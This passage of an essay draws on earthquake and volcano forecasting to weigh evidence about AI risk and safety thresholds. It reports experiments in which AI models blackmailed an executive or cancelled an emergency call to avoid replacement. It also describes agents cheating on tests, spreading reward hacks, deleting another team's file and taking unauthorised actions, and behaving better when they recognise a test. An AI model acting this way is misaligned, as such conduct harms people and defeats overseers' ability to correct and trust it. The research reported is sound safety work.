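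The trees predicted well even just after a slip, long before the bursts began. The faint sound at that stage, which researchers had taken for noise, grew steadily in variance as the next slip approached. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues think it comes from grains creaking as the block creeps forward. Trees trained on data from one load also worked at other loads, where the slips came at different intervals. This is good evidence that the sound reflects the state of the fault and not just the timing of slips in one experiment.

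Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2022) later found, in *The temporal limits of predicting fault failure*, that the sound also contains information about what the friction will do in the near future. They mention one success outside the laboratory, where similar models can estimate how a natural fault is moving during slow slip. But estimating what a fault is doing now is much easier than predicting when it will rupture.

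### Why real faults are harder

Rouet-Leduc and colleagues acknowledged that their apparatus differed from the Earth. Their block moved at about 5 thousandths of a millimetre per second, or roughly 160 metres a year, while real faults move by centimetres a year. The temperatures were also very different from those deep underground. However, the small slips before each large one follow roughly the same relation between size and frequency as natural earthquakes. This suggests that some of the physics is the same, but two systems can share that relation and still have different warning signs.

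The shortage of data is at least as serious. The trees learned from many complete cycles, whereas the dense network of instruments at Parkfield has recorded only one magnitude 6 earthquake. A laboratory sensor also sits beside the gouge, while a seismometer may be kilometres from the relevant part of the fault and pick up traffic and ocean waves too. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues left open whether instruments at the surface or in boreholes could detect the creaking.

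In the laboratory the whole block slips each time, but a rupture on a natural fault can stop within metres or run for hundreds of kilometres, so predicting when it will start would not tell officials how large an earthquake to prepare for. Even if the laboratory accuracy carried over to natural faults, an error of a tenth of a cycle would be about 50 years on a fault that ruptures every 500 years, unless the error shrank towards the end of the cycle.

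More elaborate models have not solved these problems. Zhang and colleagues conclude that forecasts of real earthquakes still fall short of what society needs. They describe a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would happen. Mignan and Broccardo got identical results with a two-parameter model. Of 141 papers on forecasting earthquakes with AI, only about two-thirds compared their model with any baseline, and most of those baselines were weak. Some of the reported progress may therefore disappear when the models are compared with a stronger baseline.

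The laboratory work was still worthwhile because it gave seismologists a specific signal to look for. Rouet-Leduc and colleagues proposed moving gradually from laboratory faults to natural ones, starting with small patches of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield that slip repeatedly in much the same way.

### Blackmail in an invented company

An AI takeover would probably need several things to go wrong. Training would have to give a system a motive that conflicts with what people want, and the system would have to act on that motive, be capable enough to succeed, and get past anyone who tried to stop it. Each AI experiment tests only some of these conditions.

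The best-known tests examine how models act when a company's plans conflict with their goals or when they are about to be replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. The company's new plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a more extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs.

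These results show that models of that generation could harm someone to protect a goal or avoid replacement. But the researchers supplied the goal, so the results don't show that training would produce such a goal by itself. They also don't show that the blackmail would have worked, or that a model could turn one success into lasting power.

Critics object that the scenarios strongly steered the models toward blackmail, because the affair, the deadline and the lack of any gentler option all appeared within a few emails. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately closed off other options, and that putting the key facts so close together may have made blackmail unusually obvious. They also knew of no such case in real use. The 96% rate therefore applies to one scenario and can't be used to estimate how often office assistants will blackmail their employers.

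Even a contrived scenario can prove that a behaviour is possible, which was in doubt before. Researchers can also vary the scenario. When Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never blackmailed anyone, but either one alone was enough to make some models do it. A difference in rates like this one is more likely to hold outside the experiment than the rates themselves, because both versions contained the same unrealistic details.

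In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used this approach on a larger scale, running 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could see each other's submissions. When Vaid told them that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else do so. That figure may depend heavily on the wording, which comes close to encouraging a shortcut.

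The comparisons are more convincing. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. In some experiments Vaid changed only the label on the cheat, and most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These results are evidence about how misbehaviour could spread, which matters to anyone who relies on one AI to check another. They don't show that agents would cooperate on a plan of their own, since each was copying a way to pass its task.

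### Pleasing the grader

The Anthropic scenarios started with a motive, so other researchers have tried to find out which motives training produces. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model whose aim is to help its users and a model whose aim is a high score behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpful work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) puts the two aims in conflict to tell them apart.

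They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The procedure had three steps:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, implying for example that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
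3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour differed.

For a coding style A and its alternative B, the basic measure is:

gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of A when the preferences are swapped

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers used styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, so nothing else should lead a model to switch. They also checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

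Across 14 coding tests, the o3 versions sided more with the grader as training went on. Their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
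|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything about the grader's preferences. The documents that favoured finishing the task therefore had little effect, and most of the gap comes from the model becoming more honest once it believed honesty would score well. This is not entirely reassuring, because its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

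The experiment tests whether training can produce a motive that developers did not intend, but not what a model with such a motive would do with power. A model that cares about its score might be obedient while a competent grader is watching. Højmark and colleagues worry mainly about cases where the grader is absent or easy to fool, or where the model could take control of the grading.

The result may also be particular to o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or OpenAI's run may have been unusual. It is too early to say, because there is only one training run for each model.

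### From one training run to the next

To say what will happen in a training run that nobody has done yet, researchers need a theory. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. If a model either shows a habit or doesn't on each attempt at a task, the change in how often it shows the habit is roughly proportional to:

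p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the habit − average reward without it)

Here p is the share of attempts that show the habit. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of attempts, and scores 0.8 on average in those and 0.5 in the rest. The product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.048, so the habit will spread, even if something else about those attempts caused the higher scores. If no attempt shows the habit, p is zero and training can't reinforce it.

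In a toy model, the equation followed the rise and fall of such traits very closely. But the match was close partly because the researchers measured the link between trait and reward during training. To make a forecast, they would have to know that link in advance.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, gives a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Its theory predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every training environment, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar hypothesis with a toy model.

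A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task's trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, while the general habit can still be rewarded up to 1,000 times. In the toy model, a general habit that starts out rarer needs more varied training to win out over the tricks, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

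This prediction is more useful than a general worry about training because an experiment could show it to be wrong. A developer could train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same amount of computing power for each copy, and then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to each. If more varied training didn't make the models side more with the grader, the result would count against the theory, at least for models of that size. If it did, the result would strengthen the case that developers can forecast one kind of unintended motive, but it would not show how a far more capable model would act on that motive.

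### How often agents cheat

Siding with the grader and cheating can each happen without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what will score well and acting on it, and reward-hacking as getting a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. A model would be reward-seeking but not reward-hacking if, for example, it noticed that it could fake a test result, decided that a grader would probably catch it, and did the work properly.

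Since December 2026, the security company Gray Swan has published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

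The range is far too wide to be luck, so developers' choices evidently make a big difference. Small gaps between models are much less informative. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, that would be 125 runs, and a single case of cheating would be 0.8% of them. Even with several times as many runs, the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, would be only a few cases. An average can also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario.

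The choice of tasks matters too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking problems, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, explains that testers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating, and both can miss it or see it where there is none. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can tell whether an agent used one. But this method may miss loopholes that agents discover for themselves.

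These tests are closer to real work than the blackmail scenarios, and they show how readily agents will break rules to finish a job. They don't test whether an agent would break rules to gain power for itself. A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have no tendency to cheat, or it may avoid cheating only because it predicts that it would be detected.

### Novices at the bench

Experiments can also test whether AI gives people a dangerous ability. One step towards a biological attack would be AI helping people without training to do difficult laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt tasks in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet.

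Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect on completion. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

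The result is evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one, and today's models are much more capable. The trial also didn't cover people with some training, or other steps in an attack, such as getting materials. Its design is still one of the best available because the participants were real novices doing real work, so it takes less guesswork to apply the results to the situation people worry about. Researchers could repeat the trial with each new generation of models, preferably with more people or easier tasks so that more participants finish.

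### When the subject recognises the test

Geophysicists can put as many sensors as they like on a laboratory fault without changing how it slips. AI models, however, process the scenarios that testers write, and their training data include a lot about how people test AI. A model may therefore recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use.

In the blackmail study, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. The model's stated view may not have caused its choice, but the result is still evidence against the idea that models misbehave in contrived scenarios only because they recognize them as tests.

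Højmark and colleagues found similar problems when they told models directly what the grader wanted. One model chose the users' preference on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. Another decided that the stated grader preference was a trap. Researchers also cannot rely on models to mention such suspicions. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training, it found signs in a small share of cases that the model was aware of a grader that neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned.

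Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. If a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, then:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests it recognises)

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real cases, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in 2% of tests. If its successor has the same rate of misbehaviour in real use but recognises 98% of tests, they will see it misbehave in 0.2%, an apparent fall of 90%.

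Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. If a model misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, its developers have found a fault, or at least a situation to investigate, whereas if it behaves well they still have to work out why. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British evaluation in August 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Those actions showed that the safeguards had failed, whether or not the agents suspected a test.

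Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. Højmark and colleagues used training to change what models believed, so the test itself contained no suspicious instruction, and they think the same approach could work for other traits. Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests that the representation was influencing its behaviour. But nobody can be sure that such a change removes every clue.

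Laboratory methods from geophysics work well on AI models for finding out which misbehaviour is possible and what makes it more common. AI researchers even have one advantage over geophysicists, since they can experiment on the model that a company will release instead of a small imitation. Their experiments are much less reliable for estimating how often models misbehave in real use, and they cannot give a probability of takeover. Unlike a fault, a model might behave differently when it believes the opportunity to take over is real, and researchers would need to rule this out to estimate that probability.

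## Alert levels and thresholds for action

Officials near a restless volcano often have to act before scientists can tell them how likely an eruption is. To help them, many observatories publish an alert level, which rates how disturbed the volcano is on a scale. When the level rises, officials may close a road, a park or a whole town. AI developers have adopted similar capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they say they will need further safeguards. Observatories have used volcano alert levels for decades, so researchers can check how often observatories raised them in time.

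### One eruption in five

Between 1990 and 2013, observatories in 11 countries used alert scales during 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes. Ideally, an observatory raises the alert level in steps as a volcano becomes more restless, so that it is near the top when the eruption begins. This happened in about 5% of cases. In another 14%, the observatory raised the level before the eruption but not far enough, which brings the share of reasonably accurate alerts to 19%. In 39% of cases the observatory never raised the level, and in another 39% it raised it only after the eruption had started.

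About a third of the alerts that observatories issued were for unrest that died down without an eruption. These alerts were correct as descriptions of the volcano's present state, but false alarms if people treated them as forecasts. Counting them all as correct raises the success rate from 19% to 55%. However, the 55% appears to leave out eruptions for which the observatory never raised the alert level, and including those would lower it to about 38%.

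Observatories raised the alert level before 43% of eruptions at volcanoes with three or four seismometers close by, compared with 14% at volcanoes with one or two. Part of this gap may come from which volcanoes get more instruments, since governments have more reason to monitor those near large towns.

The record in Alaska is similar. *Alaska Volcano Observatory alert and forecasting timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) examined 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes and counted a success when the observatory issued a formal warning before the eruption began. The observatory did so for 7 of the 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working local seismic network, and for 2 of the 32 at volcanoes without one. At monitored volcanoes, it gave warning of all four magma-driven eruptions that followed more than 15 quiet years, but of only 3 of 16 at volcanoes that erupt more often. These more active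 volcanoes supplied the most data but were the hardest to forecast, because their eruptions often have no detectable warning signs.

These success rates leave out false alarms in quiet periods. Researchers counted those too in a test at Whakaari in New Zealand from February 2020 to August 2021. A computer model updated its output every ten minutes using live data from one seismic station, and sent an email whenever the output passed a fixed threshold.

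No eruption occurred in those 18 months, and the model raised three false alarms. All three came from earthquakes elsewhere, including one of magnitude 8.1 about 900 km away. The researchers then added a filter that would have prevented these alarms. The filter is sensible, but they designed it in hindsight, so the improved model needs a new prospective test. The trial also provided no evidence about how often the model misses eruptions. Whakaari had been having an eruptive period about once every two years, so there was roughly an even chance that 18 months would pass without one.

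### Level 2 at Whakaari

Whakaari's official alert level was 2 when the volcano erupted in December 2019 and killed 22 people. The scientists who monitor it had raised the level to 2 three weeks earlier. That is the highest level for a volcano that is not erupting, though it looks like a moderate risk because New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are for minor, moderate and major eruptions that have already begun.

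The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* describes how GeoNet, the agency that sets the alert level, raised it to 4 after the eruption and lowered it to 3 later that day. Three days afterwards GeoNet lowered it to 2, on the same day that volcanologists put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50–60%. The two were consistent because the level described the volcano's current state, while the probability was about the next day. GeoNet's website warned that an eruption could happen at any level, but a tourist could easily have taken a lower number to mean less danger.

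A week before the disaster, the scientists had also estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the next four weeks, or about 0.3–0.5% a day, and tours continued. For several days after the eruption, they put the chance of another explosive eruption at 40–60% a day, but none came. If the true chance had been 50% a day, four quiet days in a row would have had a probability of about 6%. These estimates were therefore probably too high, though caution would be understandable when search teams had to go onto the island.

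### Separating the forecast from the decision

Some volcanologists argue that scientists should stop setting alert levels. A volcano does not change in steps, so the only use for separate levels is to trigger actions, and a scientist who raises the level has in effect decided that people should act. Many scales define their levels with words such as "slight", "elevated" or "intense", which leave that scientist a lot of discretion. Scientists at American observatories have said they weigh social as well as physical risks when they change a level, although their agency's policy is to rely on the science alone.

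These volcanologists think scientists should publish a probability, with its uncertainty, and elected officials should decide what probability justifies each action. Officials could still use alert levels, but they would define the levels themselves and be accountable for the consequences.

A simple scale is still useful, because pilots need to know quickly whether there may be ash on their route and few observatories employ statisticians. Switching to probabilities would not remove all the pressure on scientists either, since a volcanologist who knows that the mayor will evacuate the town at 5% can still write down 4% or 6%. But other people can later score a series of probabilities against what happened, which they cannot do with a word like "elevated".

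### The cost-loss rule

An official who receives a probability needs a rule for using it. The simplest rule compares the cost of acting, C, with the loss that acting would prevent, L. If p is the probability of an eruption, doing nothing costs pL on average, so it is cheaper to act when:

p > C/L

*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to five volcanoes. For Whakaari, it assumes that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that a catastrophic eruption without a warning costs $20 million. Officials should then close the island when the probability of an eruption is above 0.5/20 = 2.5%. But an eruption may happen when nobody is there, as in 2016. If only one missed eruption in five is catastrophic, the average loss is $4 million, and the threshold rises to 12.5%.

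The answer depends heavily on the dollar value a government assigns to a life. Ardid and colleagues cite official figures of $2.7 million in New Zealand and $12.5 million in the United States. The table applies both figures to an eruption that kills 22 people, where closure costs $0.5 million a day.

| Loss from a catastrophic eruption | Close above this daily probability, if every missed eruption is catastrophic | Close above this daily probability, if one in five is |
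|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| $59 million (22 deaths at New Zealand's figure) | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| $275 million (22 deaths at the US figure) | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The scientists' forecast of 0.3–0.5% a day exceeds only one of these six thresholds. On most of these assumptions, an official who followed the rule would have kept the island open.

The computer model might have changed the decision. Its builders later tested the improved version on the 2019 data, which they had withheld from its training. It would have issued a warning about 16 hours before the eruption, on the evening before the fatal tours. In the earlier record, about 8% of the two-day periods under a warning had contained an eruption, or roughly 4% a day, which exceeds four of the six thresholds. A sharper forecast could therefore have affected the decision as much as the value assigned to a life.

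### Forty false alarms at Ontake

Ardid and colleagues also estimated what officials would have saved by acting on a forecasting model in the past. They mostly used the model trained on many volcanoes at once. Because its output is not a probability, nobody can compare it directly with C/L. For a related model at Whakaari, an output of 0.85 meant only about a 5% chance of an eruption within two days. Ardid and colleagues therefore tried different cut-offs on past data and calculated the value of each:

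value = 1 − (C × number of false alarms + L × share of eruptions missed) / L

A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than never acting has a value of 0.

Ontake is a Japanese volcano whose eruption in 2014 killed 63 people. Ardid and colleagues assume that each false alarm there costs $1 million and that the missed eruption cost $400 million. The model would have caught the eruption after 40 false alarms, which would have cost $40 million instead of $400 million, a saving of 90%. At Whakaari, which erupted five times in about a decade, the saving over that period would have been 36%.

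The Ontake figure covers only 2013 and 2014, and almost any warning system looks worthwhile over a short period that includes the disaster it was built to predict. If the model kept raising about 20 false alarms a year, the closures would pay for themselves only if an eruption that deadly happened at least once every 20 years. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, two small eruptions harmed nobody, so the estimated saving of 46% depends on losses that Ardid and colleagues had to assume. Towards the end of that record, acting on the forecasts had cost more than doing nothing.

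Nobody can know the best cut-off in advance either. Ardid and colleagues recommend starting with one that remains worthwhile over a wide range of costs, then adjusting it as evidence comes in. They also suggest keeping a warning in force until the model's output has stayed low for several days, so that the island does not open and close every few hours. At Whakaari, this rule would have produced warnings on 118 of 1,645 days between 2015 and 2020, including the period just before the 2019 eruption. At $0.5 million a day, those closures would have cost $59 million, almost exactly the value New Zealand assigns to 22 lives. Some of those days may have come after an eruption, when the island would have closed anyway.

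A less accurate forecast can be more valuable, because a forecast's value depends on which errors it makes and what they cost. At Bezymianny in Russia, where the main danger is ash in the path of aircraft, a model trained on the volcano's own data distinguished the days before eruptions from ordinary days better than a model trained on data pooled from several volcanoes. The pooled model would still have saved slightly more money.

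### When the loss has no limit

The rule works for Whakaari because both the cost and the loss are finite. As L grows, the threshold C/L shrinks towards zero. If officials treat the loss as unlimited, any probability above zero justifies any cost. They would then respond to a one in a billion risk exactly as they would to a 50% risk, so there would be no point in improving the forecast.

Unlimited losses also make it impossible to compare two dangerous options. Suppose that continuing to develop AI carries a 2% chance of human extinction, and that a pause carries a 1% chance because less careful developers would take the lead. The expected loss is unlimited either way, so the rule cannot rank them. People could choose the option with the lower probability of extinction, but they would then have to make any sacrifice for even the smallest reduction in risk.

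A very large finite loss causes much the same problem. At $2.7 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $22 quadrillion. If a worldwide pause cost $1 trillion and would remove the risk of extinction, it would be worth the cost whenever that risk was above about 0.005%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both support the pause.

That condition is easy to meet on a volcanic island, where closing the island keeps everyone off it. A pause in AI development might remove only part of the risk. If r is the share of the risk that an action removes, the rule becomes:

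p > C/(rL)

If the pause removed only a thousandth of the risk, because some developers ignored it, the threshold in this example would rise from 0.005% to about 5%. If the pause increased the risk by giving a reckless rival the lead, no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Much of the argument about pausing AI is therefore about r, which nobody has measured.

Instead of putting a price on extinction, governments could set a maximum acceptable probability for it. They would still need to estimate the actual probability, and we cannot tell from current evidence whether the risk of takeover is 10% or 50%.

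### Anthropic's changing policy

AI developers have mostly set thresholds for capability instead of probability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most such efforts are voluntary. Like New Zealand's alert level, a capability threshold describes the current state of a system but not how likely a disaster is.

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, in September 2023. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the earlier policy committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026 it dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In the formula,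 this is a claim that r is small when only one company pauses.

The claim is plausible, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It favours honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

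How easily the company can change the rules troubles me more than the loss of the pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revisions may well be improvements, but a developer that writes its own policy can also loosen it when the results become inconvenient. The rules of the California earthquake experiment did not allow that.

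### Just under a factor of two

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Faster progress would leave developers and governments less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. In 2026, outsiders repeatedly questioned whether the company's evidence supported its claims about this risk.

In May, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Some of the evidence came from a survey of how staff used AI, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's report also relied substantially on non-public evidence.

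In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

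METR also ran its own investigation, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding that the models' scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

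These measurements are too imprecise to show whether the company is above or below two. The answer could also depend on whether the threshold applies to total progress or only to AI's contribution. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. Earthquake early-warning systems allow for uncertainty by sending alerts at a level of shaking below the one that causes damage. Anthropic could likewise have treated 1.97 as close enough to two.

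On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it, and the company based its statement on expected progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A threshold that can be met in advance is better than an alert level that can rise above 2 only after an eruption begins. But outsiders cannot easily check an expectation about models they have never seen. To make its expectation testable, the company would have to state how fast it expects progress to be, on what measure and by what date.

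Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to take its conclusion largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, out of concern that it could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, because publishing the evidence might worsen the race that the threshold is supposed to detect.

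### Pacing AI by perplexity

Developers could instead agree on a shared measure. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that they set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. As a possible yardstick, they suggested perplexity, an idea from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

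perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. If the loss of OpenAI's models keeps falling at the rate METR calculated for the period since February, their perplexity will fall by about 14% a year, compared with about 2% a year before then.

A limit on perplexity would be a much clearer threshold than "elevated" or "significantly faster". Developers could all calculate perplexity on the same text. They can often estimate a model's loss, and therefore its perplexity, before they finish training it, so they could apply the limit in advance.

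Kaplan responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate, but he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A developer near the limit could stop pretraining and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

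I think that last objection is the most important. The experiments on o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader, so a limit on perplexity alone might produce models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

Developers could reduce this problem by using several measures, such as perplexity, time horizons and the speed of AI research, and adding safeguards when any of them passes its limit. This would make it harder to avoid the limits by switching methods, but it would also cause more false alarms. If five independent measures each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 23% chance of at least one.

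### Who reads the instruments and who pays

GeoNet publishes its seismic data from Whakaari, which allowed university researchers to build and test a rival forecast. An AI developer, by contrast, usually owns the instruments, decides which readings to publish, sets the threshold and chooses the response. Even a conscientious company would find it hard to make these decisions impartially when a warning could delay its next product.

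Outside evaluators help, but they depend on the companies they evaluate. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access to their models in the past. Its criticism of two Anthropic reports is good evidence that this dependence has not silenced it. The greater weakness is that a company can refuse access next time. METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, but a law could go further by guaranteeing access and letting a public body read the redacted evidence.

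False alarms and misses also harm different people. When officials close Whakaari, tour operators lose income, and Ardid and colleagues warn that operators may lobby against closures. An eruption without a warning can kill visitors and guides. An AI developer that delays a model unnecessarily bears much of the cost itself, but a disaster could harm people everywhere.

This difference can lead an honest company to set its threshold too high. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $1 billion and would prevent an accident costing society $100 billion, of which the developer would pay only $10 billion. The delay is worthwhile for society if the probability of the accident is above 1%, but for the developer only if it is above 10%. If both agree that the probability is 5%, the developer will still want to release the model without delay. Making developers liable for more of the harm would narrow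 the gap, but no company could compensate the victims of an AI takeover.

The cost-loss rule can be applied to AI incidents that people can recover from, such as break-ins, once there are enough cases to turn a monitor's output into a probability. It does not give a usable threshold for AI takeover, because nobody can yet estimate the probability of takeover well enough or say how much of the risk a given action would remove. Governments can still divide the work as some volcanologists recommend, with independent scientists taking the measurements and officials deciding beforehand what each result will trigger.

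## Public warnings when the probability is low

After officials decide what action each probability should trigger, they still have to explain the risk to the public. Earthquake probabilities are nearly always small. A 1% chance of disaster within a week is too low to justify evacuating a city, but people who live in weak buildings would want to know about it. Italian officials handled a risk of this kind badly in 2009. Japan now has a standard way of announcing such risks, which is a useful comparison for public warnings about AI takeover.

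### The week before L'Aquila

Small earthquakes began to shake the area around L'Aquila in October 2008. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) gives the prosecutor's count of 69 in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March. Meanwhile, a laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was predicting earthquakes from radon gas measured with home-made detectors. At least two of his predictions were false alarms, and the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the disaster. But he alarmed many people, and officials had no forecast of their own. On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, but a magnitude 4.1 earthquake struck that afternoon.

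Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, then called a meeting in L'Aquila of the Major Risks Commission, a panel of scientists that advises the government. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs what happened from the trial documents. In a phone call, Bertolaso told a regional official that the meeting would be "more of a media move" to calm people. He said the scientists would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy, so the big one would never come.

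Small earthquakes make a larger one nearby more likely in the short term, and they release too little energy to remove the danger. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4, so a hundred magnitude 4 earthquakes would release less than 4% as much.

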